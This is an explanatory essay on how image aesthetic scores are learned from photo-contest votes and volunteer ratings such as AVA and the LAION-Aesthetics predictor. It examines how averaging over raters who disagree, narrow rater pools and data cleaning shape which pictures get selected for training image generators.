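# Learning aesthetic preferences from online photo ratings, and the problem of averaging over people who disagree

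## How many people's ratings become one score

An aesthetic score is a number meant to express how good a picture looks. People can supply it by marking a photo out of ten, or a computer model can predict it from the picture alone. Mathematicians had earlier tried to write formulas for beauty (George Birkhoff published one in 1933), but current methods start from examples. Maître, in *Assessment of Beauty with subjectivity*, dates this approach to the mid-1990s, when researchers began measuring properties such as focus and colour harmony in photos that people had already judged. Around 2015, these hand-designed measurements were replaced by neural networks, which learn what to measure from the examples.

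Most of these models give each picture one score, the same for every viewer. The score usually represents the mean rating across all raters. Using such scores to select or generate pictures can produce bland or similar results, for at least three reasons. The raters may disagree, so that the average fits few of them; they may come from a narrow pool; or a developer may optimize a generator so heavily for a single score, whatever it measures, that variety disappears. Disagreement can have this effect even when the raters are perfectly representative and no generator is optimized, so it deserves separate treatment.

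### Gathering ratings and learning to predict them

Some ratings come from photography websites, where members vote on each other's pictures and researchers copy the votes. AVA, the best-known collection of these, holds about 255,000 photos from contests at the amateur site DPChallenge, with about 200 votes per photo on a scale from 1 to 10. Other researchers recruit people to give ratings. For *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) paid 757 online crowd workers in the United States a dollar each to rate 225 everyday photos for beauty, from 1 to 7. For *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) recruited 145 people, mostly through their institution's mailing list, and each spent about 15 hours on roughly 650 artworks, fashion photos and landscape videos. Some projects show people two pictures and record which one they prefer, instead of asking for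 a number.

To train on numerical ratings, a model turns each photo into a list of numbers (its features), predicts a score from them, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the difference between that prediction and the score people gave. After many thousands of photos, the developers freeze the weights, and the model can score photos that nobody has rated.

Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, started with networks already trained to recognise objects, replaced the last layer and retrained them on AVA. Many later scorers start from CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP's numbers contain much of the information a scorer needs, although it was not trained to judge beauty. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image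 Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) uses about the simplest scorer possible, a weighted sum of CLIP's numbers with the weights fitted to AVA's mean ratings. The widely used LAION aesthetic predictor is only slightly more complex. According to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), its second version adds five layers on top of CLIP and leaves CLIP unchanged.

To test a scorer, researchers hold back some rated photos and compute the correlation between the predicted and actual mean ratings. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two lists rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relation. Pearson's version compares the ratings themselves, while Spearman's compares only their order. Talebi and Milanfar's best network reached a Pearson correlation of 0.64 and a Spearman correlation of 0.61 on AVA. Jang, Lee and Lee (2022), in *Modeling,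 Quantifying, and Predicting Subjectivity of Image Aesthetics*, measured 0.72 on both for a newer network. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025), a simple readout from two of OpenAI's CLIP models ordered AVA photos with a correlation of about 0.7, and retraining the whole network did no better. These figures all measure agreement with an average, so a model can score well while agreeing only loosely with any one person.

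### What the scores are for

The oldest use of these scores is to rank a large collection or throw out the weak pictures. Talebi and Milanfar also used their scores to guide photo editing. They tried 726 combinations of detail, shadow and brightness settings on a photo and looked for the one that scored best. The network tended to give higher scores to versions with high contrast and boosted detail.

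Developers of image generators use scores to decide which pictures a generator learns from. *Fine-T2I* (2026) keeps real photos only if an off-the-shelf aesthetic predictor gives them 6.5 or more, though it notes that a single number can miss subtle composition and lighting in professional work. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) keeps the top 70% by aesthetic score, which comes from a general vision-language model that answers questions about each picture. To help refine a pool of about 5 billion images, *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains its own scorer on judgments between pairs of pictures, some made by people and some by other models.

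Scores also shape generators after this first training. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, then use its score to judge or tune a generator. Preference tuning trains the generator further so that its pictures score higher or match people's choices more closely. When the data are choices between pairs, the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each picture a score *s* and sets the chance that people prefer picture 1 to picture 2 at 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a current reward model of this kind, fitted to about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. Its input is a prompt and a picture, with no information about the viewer, so it too produces one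 score for everybody.

### Four parts of a rating

Suppose the raters put a photo at 6 on average, and one person gives it 8. Perhaps this person marks everything a point high. Perhaps they like fog more than most people do, and would say so again next year. Perhaps they were in a good mood, or clicked carelessly. A simple model of ratings adds these up:

rating = what raters share about the picture + the rater's strictness + taste difference + random error

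The 8 might be 6 + 1 + 1.5 − 0.5. To separate the parts, a researcher needs to know who gave which rating, and needs some people to rate the same pictures twice. Strictness shows up in a person's average over many pictures. Error is whatever changes the second time. The remainder is a taste difference, a lasting departure from other people's ratings of particular pictures. Researchers cannot separate these parts in AVA because, as Maître points out, it does not record who voted.

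In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces, then rated them all again a week later. Half of the women were told to follow their own taste. The first two rows below give the results for that half as percentages of the total variation in the ratings, with small effects of the session making up the rest. The third row is a rough estimate from Brielmann and Pelli's data.

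| Pictures | Shared | Strictness | Taste difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract paintings | 16 | 13 | 47 | 23 |
| Faces | 45 | 10 | 26 | 18 |
| Everyday photos | 36 | 14 | about 40 | about 10 |

A photo's mean rating explains 36% of the variation in individual ratings and a rater's own mean explains 14%, which leaves half for individual taste and error together. Another 59 people rated 45 photos twice, and their two sets of ratings correlated at roughly 0.88, so error is the smaller part of that half. But they gave both ratings in the same session, so some of what looks like stable taste may be memory of the first rating. Brielmann and Pelli themselves put shared taste at only 19%, but they squared the correlation between raters. If two people's ratings have a common part, their correlation already equals that part's share of the variation, so squaring it makes the share too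 small.

Even so, for photos, differences in taste are at least as large as shared taste, and for abstract art they are far larger. Hayashi and colleagues found the same kind of gap, with agreement of 0.19 to 0.24 between raters and 0.57 to 0.59 between a rater's first and second ratings. Such disagreement limits how well any model that gives one score per picture can predict individual ratings. A perfect predictor of the mean would correlate at only about 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with individual ratings of the everyday photos, and at about 0.4 with those of the paintings. Higashi (2026) observes in *The shape of individual differences in judgment* that researchers have measured the size of such disagreement many times, but its shape much less often.

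The wording of the question also affects the share of taste differences. When Leder and colleagues told the other half of their raters to judge what people in general would like, the share for the paintings fell from 47% to 38%.

### What averaging removes

Most scorers learn by minimising squared error, the gap between prediction and rating multiplied by itself. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the general rule: the best single prediction under squared error is the mean, and under absolute error (the plain size of the gap) it is the median. For squared error the reason fits on one line. If a model predicts *s* for a picture, then

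average of (rating − *s*)² = variance of the ratings + (mean rating − *s*)²

If a model predicts a single score *s* for a photo, its average squared error is the variance of the ratings plus the squared difference between *s* and their mean. The variance depends only on how much people disagree, so no choice of *s* can reduce it. The second term is zero when *s* is the mean. Suppose half the raters give a photo a 9 and the other half give it a 3. The model predicts 6, a rating nobody gave, because the squared error is then 9 for every rater. Predicting 9 would give an error of 0 for one half and 36 for the other, an average of 18.

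Developers often average the ratings before training, giving the model each picture's mean instead of the separate votes. When each picture has very few ratings, the averaging happens during training instead. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the LAION predictor, reports 210.1 ratings per image in AVA but only 1.2 and 1.48 in the other two collections used to train that model. With one vote per picture, the model learns to predict roughly the average vote on pictures with similar features, and those votes may come from quite different people.

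Averaging is popular for good reasons. Random errors cancel out because some are too high and others too low. If the same people rate every picture, a harsh rater lowers all the averages equally, so the ranking doesn't change. If different people rate different pictures, a standard correction helps. It takes the average difference between a person's marks and the mean marks of the pictures they rated, and subtracts it from all of that person's marks.

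A mean score becomes more precise as more people rate the photo. Its standard error, the typical distance from the mean that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, is the spread of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters. The ratings of a typical AVA photo have a spread (standard deviation) of about 1.4 points, so the standard error is about 0.6 with 5 raters, 0.1 with 210, and 0.01 with 21,000. The spread stays at about 1.4 because adding raters doesn't make them disagree less.

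So an average can be very reliable even when raters agree very little. In Leder and colleagues' data, two raters' marks for the paintings correlated at about 0.2, yet the reliability of the group's means was 0.92. By the standard formula, the means of *n* raters whose marks correlate at *r* have a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which gives 0.92 for 47 raters at 0.2. Reliability this high means that a second group of the same kind of people would produce nearly the same means, but it doesn't measure how many of them would be happy with the top-ranked picture.

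Averaging cancels differences in taste as well as error and differences in strictness, because all three push ratings both above and below the mean. Cancelling the error loses nothing of value.

### Three photos and two groups

A small example shows what can follow. Two groups of raters mark three photos.

| | Grainy street photo | Misty landscape | Clean sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9 | 3 | 7 |
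| Group B | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Mean, equal groups | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Both groups give 19 points in total, so neither is stricter. The example has no random error either, so the groups disagree only because their tastes differ. The sunset gets the highest combined score, although it is nobody's favourite.

If A's share of the raters is *p*, the street photo's mean is 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p*, the landscape's is 9 − 6*p*, and the sunset's stays at 7. The street photo wins when *p* is above two thirds, and the landscape wins when *p* is below one third. In both cases the result is **majority rule**, because the larger group's favourite wins. Between those limits the sunset wins as a **compromise**, since it is everyone's second choice.

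The range of *p* over which the sunset wins depends on how highly the two groups rate it. If both gave it 8, it would win for any *p* between one sixth and five sixths. At 6 it would never win outright. A model trained on the individual ratings to minimize absolute error would predict each photo's median, which is the larger group's rating, so that group's favorite would always win. Votes between pairs of pictures don't record how strongly people prefer one to the other, and they can produce a different winner from the same two groups.

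If everyone has to look at the same picture, the one with the highest mean score gives the largest total satisfaction, so the sunset is a sensible choice for a shared wall. But if each viewer could have their own picture, choosing the sunset for everyone gives each of them a 7 instead of a 9. Under majority rule with *p* at 0.8, group A gets its 9 and group B gets a 3. Selecting training images by mean score has a similar effect to choosing the sunset for everyone. With equal groups, a filter that keeps images scoring 6.5 or more keeps the sunset and discards both groups' favourites.

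Real raters seldom split into two clearly separate camps. Jang and colleagues found a single peak in the votes for about 95% of AVA photos. Raters may still differ in taste, because a gradual range of tastes, or two camps whose ratings are fairly close, can also produce a single peak. Jang and colleagues also show two AVA photos with nearly the same mean score, about 5.92. The votes for one cluster around that value, while the votes for the other are spread over the whole scale. A model that predicts only the mean treats the two photos alike.

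The example also shows how three kinds of model differ. A generic model predicts one score per picture for everybody, here 6, 6 and 7. A personalised model predicts one person's ratings, usually from a few they have already given, and for a member of A it should predict 9, 3 and 7. A group model predicts ratings for a defined audience or community, or for a cluster of similar raters, so the only information it needs about a viewer is their group.

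A narrow pool of raters is a separate problem from averaging, and calculating the mean correctly would not fix it. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the raters but only 40% of the eventual audience. The street photo ranks first, with a score of 7.8, but its mean score among the audience would be 5.4, well below the sunset's. Adding raters from the same pool would only make the 7.8 more precise.

Routine data cleaning can also shift the balance. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) treats each rating as true quality plus the rater's bias plus noise, with more noise for some raters than for others and no term for taste. Its procedure gives less weight to people whose ratings scatter widely around the consensus, which is reasonable for its purpose, measuring the technical quality of video. If A makes up 60% of the raters, the plain means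 for the three photos are 6.6, 5.4 and 7, so the sunset leads. On the two contested photos, members of A are 2.4 points from the mean and members of B are 3.6, so the procedure gives each A rater 2.25 times the weight of a B rater. This raises A's effective share to 77% and the street photo's score to 7.6, which puts it first, and further rounds raise its score more. The procedure cannot distinguish a steady minority taste from carelessness. Hayashi and colleagues instead dropped raters who contradicted their own earlier ratings, gave almost everything the same mark or answered too fast, so a rater could disagree with everyone else and still pass.

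## Photo-contest votes as training data: DPChallenge and the AVA dataset

A model that learns taste from examples needs thousands of photos that people have already rated. Commissioning that many ratings is expensive, but photography websites offered them for free. In *Studying Aesthetics in Photographic Images Using a Computational Approach* (2006), Datta, Joshi and colleagues used ratings from Photo.net, a site with more than 400,000 members, who rated each other's photos from 1 to 7 for aesthetics and separately for originality. The researchers wrote that, ideally, a random sample of people would have rated the photos under controlled conditions, but they lacked the resources for that.

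They downloaded 3,581 photos with their average scores, some from only two ratings. The averages for aesthetics and originality differed by more than a point for only about 1% of the photos, so they dropped originality. They computed 56 measurements for each photo, many based on photographers' rules of thumb. One is the share of the picture's fine detail that lies in the middle four of 16 blocks. A high share suggests a sharp subject against a blurred background.

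Their main test was to tell photos scoring above 5.8 from those scoring below 4.2. They left out everything in between because small differences in score might be noise. With 15 of the measurements, their program sorted 70% of the photos correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Predicting the actual scores was harder. The measurements accounted for 28% of the variance, and the same procedure still accounted for about 6% when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

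Datta and colleagues liked Photo.net because its raters ranged from amateurs to professionals. They took the amateurs to represent the general population, which is doubtful because most people never join a photography site. Three of the same researchers, Datta, Li and Wang (2008), later discussed how the target audience changes the problem, in *Algorithmic Inferencing of Aesthetics and Emotion in Natural Images*. Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014), in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, found that more than 30% of the Photo.net photos had decorative borders added by the photographer and that bordered photos tended to score well, so a model could gain accuracy just by detecting borders.

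### How a DPChallenge contest works

The same three researchers had by then built a dataset about 70 times larger. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) collects the photos from 1,447 contests at DPChallenge. Each photo has between 78 and 549 votes, and the dataset records how many people gave it each mark from 1 to 10, along with the title of the contest.

According to DPChallenge's *Help Center*, a contest usually has a week for entries, a week for voting and a week for showing the results. Entrants normally have to take their photo during the entry week, and the site limits how they can edit it. Anyone with a free account can vote in the open contests, whether or not they enter a photo. Each voter sees the entries in a different random order, and their votes count only if they score at least 20% of the entries. The photo with the highest average score wins.

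One contest, "Skyscape", ran in July 2010 and asked for photos with the sky as their subject. Marchesotti and colleagues report that its 136 entries drew 16,009 votes, or about 118 each, with an average score of 5.64. The number of voters would be about 118 if each had rated every photo, or about 590 if each had stopped at 20% of the photos.

Little is known about the voters. Murray and colleagues describe them as amateur and professional photographers "with a practiced eye" and value their votes as a record of how hobbyists and professionals see photos. They don't claim that the votes represent the general public's taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* infers that most voters were western, because the site is in English and less than a third of the world's population used the internet in those years. This inference is plausible, but it isn't based on a survey of the voters.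 Voters also choose which contests to judge, and four of the five contests with the most votes per photo involved nudes or lingerie.

Under DPChallenge's *Voting Guidelines*, voters should consider the contest's topic and adjust their marks accordingly. They may not ask the site to disqualify an off-topic entry, but they can give it a lower mark. A superb portrait might get a 4 in "Skyscape" and an 8 in a portrait contest. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* therefore treats votes as comparable within a contest but not between contests. A model that learns only from pictures and their mean ratings cannot account for this difference between contests.

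### What the AVA votes look like

Murray and colleagues found that a bell curve fits the votes fairly well for photos with a mean score between 2 and 8, which make up 99.77% of the photos. Closer to the ends of the scale, the curves become lopsided because nobody can vote below 1 or above 10.

The average mark depends on the contest's theme. Across the whole dataset it is about 5.5, but the contests with the lowest averages included "At Rest" (4.75), "Despair" (4.79), "Fear" (4.80), "Bored" (4.81) and "Pain" (4.82). Murray and colleagues suggest that unpleasant themes lower people's marks, but "At Rest", the lowest of all, isn't obviously unpleasant. Perhaps feelings and abstract ideas are just hard to photograph, so these contests attract weaker entries. Who enters does seem to matter, since two of the five highest-scoring contests were open only to previous winners. We can't tell from the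 contest averages which explanation is right, but under either one, a model trained on the marks may learn to give lower scores to pictures of fear and pain.

Murray and colleagues also compared photos with similar mean scores but different spreads of votes. Photos with a wide spread seemed more likely to be "edgy or subject to interpretation", while those with a narrow spread tended to have conventional subjects and styles. One photo in the "Faceless" contest had a mean of 5.46 and a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with about 1.4 for a typical photo. The comments suggested that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude.

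This finding matters for the question of blandness, but it rests on the researchers' impressions of example photos. They had no separate measure of how conventional a photo was. Some of the disagreement may also be about whether a photo fit the contest's theme, which voters can dispute even if they have the same taste in photos. Of the 20 contests with the least disagreement, 11 were free studies, which have no set theme.

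A divisive photo can still get a very high average if enough people love it. Murray and colleagues found more disagreement about photos with mean scores above 6.6 or below 4.5 than about those in the middle. Talebi and Milanfar give the example of a photo from a contest called "Extreme super moon", which had a mean of 7.84 and a standard deviation of 2.08.

### From ten marks to "high" and "low" quality

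Murray and colleagues criticised reducing the votes to a mean, because the mean doesn't show how far people agree. In their own experiments, however, they reduced the votes further, labelling photos "high quality" or "low quality" according to whether the mean was above or below 5. Many later researchers used the same cutoff.

The labels discard almost everything that is distinctive about AVA. A photo with a mean of 5.05 gets the same label as one with 7.8. It gets a different label from one with 4.95, although another 210 voters might well reverse the order of those two. The labels also turn the theme effect into a difference in "quality", so an average entry in "Fear" counts as low quality and an average entry in "Skyscape" as high.

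Some datasets removed the difficult cases. CUHK, an earlier collection from DPChallenge, kept only the top and bottom tenth of 60,000 photos. By 2011, models could tell the two groups apart with more than 90% accuracy. CUHKPQ kept a photo only if at least eight out of ten viewers agreed on its label. Murray and colleagues kept photos with middling mean scores in their test set but tried dropping them from the training set, which improved accuracy for a given number of training photos. If half the voters give a photo a 2 and the other half give it an 8, its mean is 5, so this method drops it along with photos that everyone finds average.

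Accuracy on AVA's high/low test rose from about 67% in 2012 to nearly 82% for Talebi and Milanfar's best network in 2017. Jang and colleagues' best result in 2022 was about 80%. The experiments divided the photos differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy had clearly stopped improving much. The best correlation with the actual mean ratings rose clearly between the 2017 and 2022 studies, an improvement that did not show up in high/low accuracy.

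### Predicting the whole distribution

A model can try to predict how many people will give a photo each mark, instead of reducing the votes to a mean or a label. Researchers had attempted this by 2011 with 1,224 photos and about 28 votes for each. AVA made it practical for neural networks, and two such networks appeared in 2017, one in *Predicting Aesthetic Score Distribution through Cumulative Jensen-Shannon Divergence* and the other Talebi and Milanfar's NIMA.

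NIMA's last layer produces ten numbers that add up to 1, each the predicted share of voters giving a particular mark. Multiplying each mark by its share and adding the results gives the predicted mean. The ten numbers also give a predicted standard deviation.

To train such a network, developers need a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the real one. The usual measure for sorting things into categories, cross-entropy, takes no account of the order of the marks. If everyone gave a photo a 9, a confident prediction of 8 would be as bad as a confident prediction of 1. Talebi and Milanfar instead used the **earth mover's distance**. If the votes are piles of earth along the scale, this is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving more earth or moving it further takes more work. For ten marks in order, the formula is

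distance = ( (1/10) × sum over *k* from 1 to 10 of |*P*(*k*) − *Q*(*k*)|^*r* )^(1/*r*)

Here *P*(*k*) is the share of real votes at mark *k* or below, and *Q*(*k*) is the predicted share. With *r* = 1, the distance is the average number of marks each vote has to move, divided by ten. Talebi and Milanfar trained with *r* = 2, which is easier to optimise, and reported their results with *r* = 1.

Suppose half the voters give a photo a 3 and the other half give it a 9. One model predicts that everyone will give it a 6, and another predicts that half will give it a 4 and half an 8. The table shows the share of votes at or below each mark, which is always 0 at mark 1 and 1 at mark 10.

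| Mark | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Predicted: all 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted: half 4, half 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The "all 6" prediction differs from the real votes by 0.5 at six marks, so with *r* = 1 its distance is 3/10 = 0.3. Every vote would have to move three marks to match the real votes. The other prediction differs by 0.5 at only two marks, for a distance of 0.1. With *r* = 2 the distances are about 0.39 and 0.22. Both predictions have the correct mean of 6, so training a model only on means would not favor the better one.

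NIMA's best distance on AVA was 0.050, which means that its predicted votes would have to move half a mark on average to match the real ones. But most AVA photos have similar bell-shaped vote distributions, so a model can get a small distance without predicting which photos divide people. Talebi and Milanfar found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the predicted and real standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the means.

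In 2022, Jang and colleagues raised the figure for standard deviations to about 0.32 by having the network also predict the shape of a smooth curve fitted to the votes. Most of the remaining error isn't due to chance in who voted. With 210 votes, chance would typically shift a standard deviation of 1.4 by about 0.07, while their predictions were off by about 0.15 on average. Whether a photo divides people may depend on things that are hard to tell from the picture, such as whether a joke is offensive, or on the contest's theme, which the network doesn't receive.

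Even a perfect prediction of the distribution would leave out who disagrees with whom. Suppose a street photo and a landscape each get a 9 from half the voters and a 3 from the other half. A gallery with both photos has something for everyone if the people who love one dislike the other, but it would disappoint half the voters if the same people love both. The distributions are identical in the two cases, and because AVA doesn't identify its voters, researchers can't tell which case they are looking at.

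### Favourites and written critiques

Clicks are easier to collect than ratings. Schwarz, Wieschollek and Lensch (2016), in *Will People Like Your Image?*, gathered about 380,000 photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site where users can mark photos as favourites. They scored each photo as log(favourites) / log(views). The logarithms are meant to make old and new photos comparable. If favourites and views both grow exponentially, both logarithms grow in proportion to time, and time cancels out of the ratio. But the formula oddly gives the same score, 0.5, to a photo with 100 favourites from 10,000 views and one with 10 favourites from 100 views, although ten times the share of viewers favourited the second.

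In a test of the scores, crowd workers chose the more aesthetically pleasing photo in each of 700 pairs, with five workers judging each pair. Their choices matched the scores 78% of the time when the two scores differed by more than 0.1, and 89% when they differed by more than 0.4. So the clicks reflect widely shared preferences, even though people sometimes save a photo for its subject, such as a new phone.

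Click totals contain even less information about disagreement than AVA's ratings. If 5% of viewers save a photo, the other 95% may have hated it, found it pleasant or barely looked at it. With yes-or-no data, the average also determines the variance, so the data can't show whether people disagree more about one photo than another with the same share of clicks.

Written comments can explain why people disagree. Nearly every photo in AVA has at least one, and Marchesotti and colleagues counted 2.9 million comments from 27,557 members. DPChallenge hides votes and comments until voting ends, so comments written before then are independent of other people's opinions. In 2014, Marchesotti and colleagues predicted AVA's mean ratings from the words in the comments with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.45 from the best visual measurements they tested. They also found that 3,983 members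 had each written at least 100 comments. In principle, researchers could use these comments to follow one person's taste across many photos, which they can't do with the votes.

Vera Nieto, Celona and Fernandez-Labrador (2022), in *Understanding Aesthetics with Language*, used comments as a substitute for ratings. They collected about 74,000 photos and 220,000 critiques from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for criticism. A language model trained on tweets estimated how likely each critique was to be negative, neutral or positive. They counted negative as 0, neutral as 0.5 and positive as 1, and averaged the results for each photo. When they applied the method to AVA's comments, the scores correlated at 0.64 with the mean ratings.

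The method makes some strange mistakes, such as giving 0.90 out of 1 to the comment "What do you love about it specifically?", which is a question and may not be praise. With only about three critiques per photo, one such mistake can change the score a lot. Critiques also contain specific reasons, such as a distracting background or a sky that is too dark, and averaging the critiques into a single number discards those reasons.

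Their experiments also show how misleading high/low accuracy can be. Comments on DPChallenge are mostly positive, so nearly all AVA photos count as "high" by this method. NIMA sorted them with 90% accuracy, but its correlation with the comment-based scores was only 0.25. Another model had a much better correlation of 0.57, but its accuracy was only 76%.

### What is still in use in 2026

NIMA and other networks of its time are now mainly of historical interest, because a simple readout from CLIP ranks AVA photos better than NIMA did. Some developers, including those of WeLM-Image and Intern Lumina U2, have stopped using contest votes.

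AVA is still used to test reward models and build other tools. It supplied about 60% of the images used to train the LAION aesthetic predictor, which developers still use to filter web images. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, LAION had not released a newer aesthetic model as of January 2026. The predictor was trained on AVA's mean ratings, which leave out the spread of the votes.

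## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor: contest votes and volunteers' ratings applied to the web

AVA's ratings reached Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, through a small scoring model from LAION. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded LAION in 2021 as a non-profit to release open datasets and models. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, lists 5.86 billion web images with the descriptions websites attach to them. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp traced about 155 million to Pinterest, 140 million to Shopify stores and 72 million to SlidePlayer, a site for sharing PowerPoint slides. A generator trained on everything would learn from many product shots and slides, so LAION wanted an automatic way to select the attractive pictures.

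### How the predictor turns a picture into a score

Schuhmann (2022) describes two versions of the predictor in *LAION-Aesthetics*. He fitted the first to about 5,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, although the number is 4,000 in LAION's notes on that version. For the second, the one in common use, he combined three collections of ratings.

Scoring takes two steps. First, CLIP turns the picture into 768 numbers, which the software rescales so that their squares add up to 1. Then the predictor computes a weighted sum:

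score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*x*₇₆₈

The *x*s are the picture's numbers. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same for every picture. Training sets them to minimize the squared error between the scores and people's average ratings.

The copy of the predictor's code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers, but the non-linear steps that would normally sit between them are switched off. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so the five layers do no more than the formula above.

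If the 768 numbers describe an arrow of length 1, the score depends only on the angle between that arrow and a fixed direction given by the weights. Raising the threshold narrows the permitted angle. Pictures that pass have this direction in common, though they can differ in all the others. LAION also used the idea for search by averaging the CLIP numbers of pictures at each score level. Users could add one of these averages to a query to get better-looking results.

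In a weighted sum, each of CLIP's numbers also has a fixed weight, whatever the photo shows. If one number rises with soft golden light, the same rise adds as much to the score of a news photo of a fire as to the score of a portrait.

Schuhmann had tried networks with the non-linear steps switched on, and their errors were slightly lower, but he chose the simple version because he preferred the way it ranked LAION-5B's pictures. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, who investigated the predictor's history for *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found an unlisted video in which he explains that he used each of the three collections once, rather than repeating any to give it more weight, because that looked best to him. He also says that he can no longer find some of the code, and he encourages others to try better models and larger datasets.

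Taylor and colleagues conclude that he designed the predictor to his own taste, which seems too strong. He chose between models that were fitted to the same ratings and had nearly the same errors, so his taste could only decide among rankings that fit the ratings about equally well. How much it affected the predictor depends on how differently the rejected models ranked the pictures, which someone could check by scoring a sample with the chosen model and the rejected ones.

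### Who supplied the ratings

Taylor and colleagues give the make-up of the training data.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training pictures | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Kind of picture | Contest photos | AI-generated | Logos from the web |
| Raters | Unknown | 294 | 18 |
| Mean ratings per picture | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
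| Median ratings per picture | 201 | 1 | 1 |

For Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, John David Pressman, then a researcher at the company Stability AI, ran a bot on the chat service Discord. Volunteers typed in prompts, the bot generated pictures, and the volunteers rated them from 1 to 10. According to Biderman in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, the collection has over 238,000 pictures from more than 40,000 prompts, but just over 176,000 ratings, so many of the pictures have no rating. Schuhmann added LAION-Logos to help the predictor judge pictures containing text. He describes it as 15,000 logos, fewer than Taylor and colleagues counted.

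Nobody knows how many people's ratings trained the predictor. Murray and colleagues mention "hundreds" of photographers and give no total for AVA. AVA had at least 549 voters, since one photo has that many votes. It may have had far more, because 27,557 members commented on its photos. The other two collections add at most 312 people.

The 312 Simulacra volunteers have a disproportionate influence on the predictor. AVA contains about 54 million votes, or 99.6% of all the ratings in the three collections. But the training data has one average score per picture, and the typical Simulacra picture was rated by only one volunteer, so that one rating counts as much as 210 votes on a contest photo. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the Simulacra ratings, about 3,000 each.

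*Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023), a comparison of image collections used in research on aesthetics, questions whether collections with few ratings per image are representative. The lowest number of ratings per image in any collection it compared was five. With one rating per picture, what the predictor learns from the volunteers will mostly reflect the tastes of those who rated the most pictures.

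All three groups were probably narrow in other ways too. Pressman warns in the documentation that the Simulacra raters were mostly western AI developers and enthusiasts, whose taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active reviewers on DPChallenge, who had together given more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who stated a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Even if all those 7.5 million reviews were votes on AVA photos, they would make up only about 14% of AVA's votes, so AVA depends much less on its most active raters than Simulacra does.

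In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna argues that these systems pass on the taste of "a very select group of people" and proposes collecting ratings from the Global South and from people who don't use image generators. Those ratings would make the average more representative, but the predictor would still output an average.

### Marks that don't mean the same thing

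According to Schuhmann, the predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The AVA voters, who rated most of the training pictures, instead judged how good each photo was as an entry in a themed contest. Taylor and colleagues point out that this makes AVA's ratings relative to a theme, while the ratings in the other two collections are absolute.

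This can distort the scores in two ways. One is the theme effect in AVA itself, where entries in contests such as "Fear" got lower marks. The other comes from combining the collections. Suppose the Simulacra volunteers gave generated pictures 5 on average, while contest photos averaged 5.5. If the two kinds of picture can be told apart by their CLIP numbers, training will add about half a point to anything that looks like a contest photo, although nobody compared a contest photo with a generated picture. The volunteers might just have been stricter. A developer could avoid this by fitting a separate constant for each collection and leaving it out when scoring new pictures.

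The wording of LAION's question seems to be a smaller problem. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, used pictures of buildings to compare it with other instructions and other methods, such as choosing between two pictures. LAION's question did better than asking people to rank the pictures, and as well as the other alternatives. Offerman also found that the predictor's scores agreed only partly with people's ratings, and differed particularly for pictures that people rated very high or very low.

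We would expect disagreement at the extremes from this training data. AVA's mean ratings lie mostly near 5.5, and Talebi and Milanfar note that a model trained on them usually gives predictions close to that value. Training on squared error also encourages such predictions, although filters depend on the extremes.

### Filtering 2.37 billion pictures

Schuhmann scored all 2.37 billion pictures in LAION-5B with English captions and published lists of those above various thresholds.

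| Score at least | Pictures | Share of English-captioned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% |

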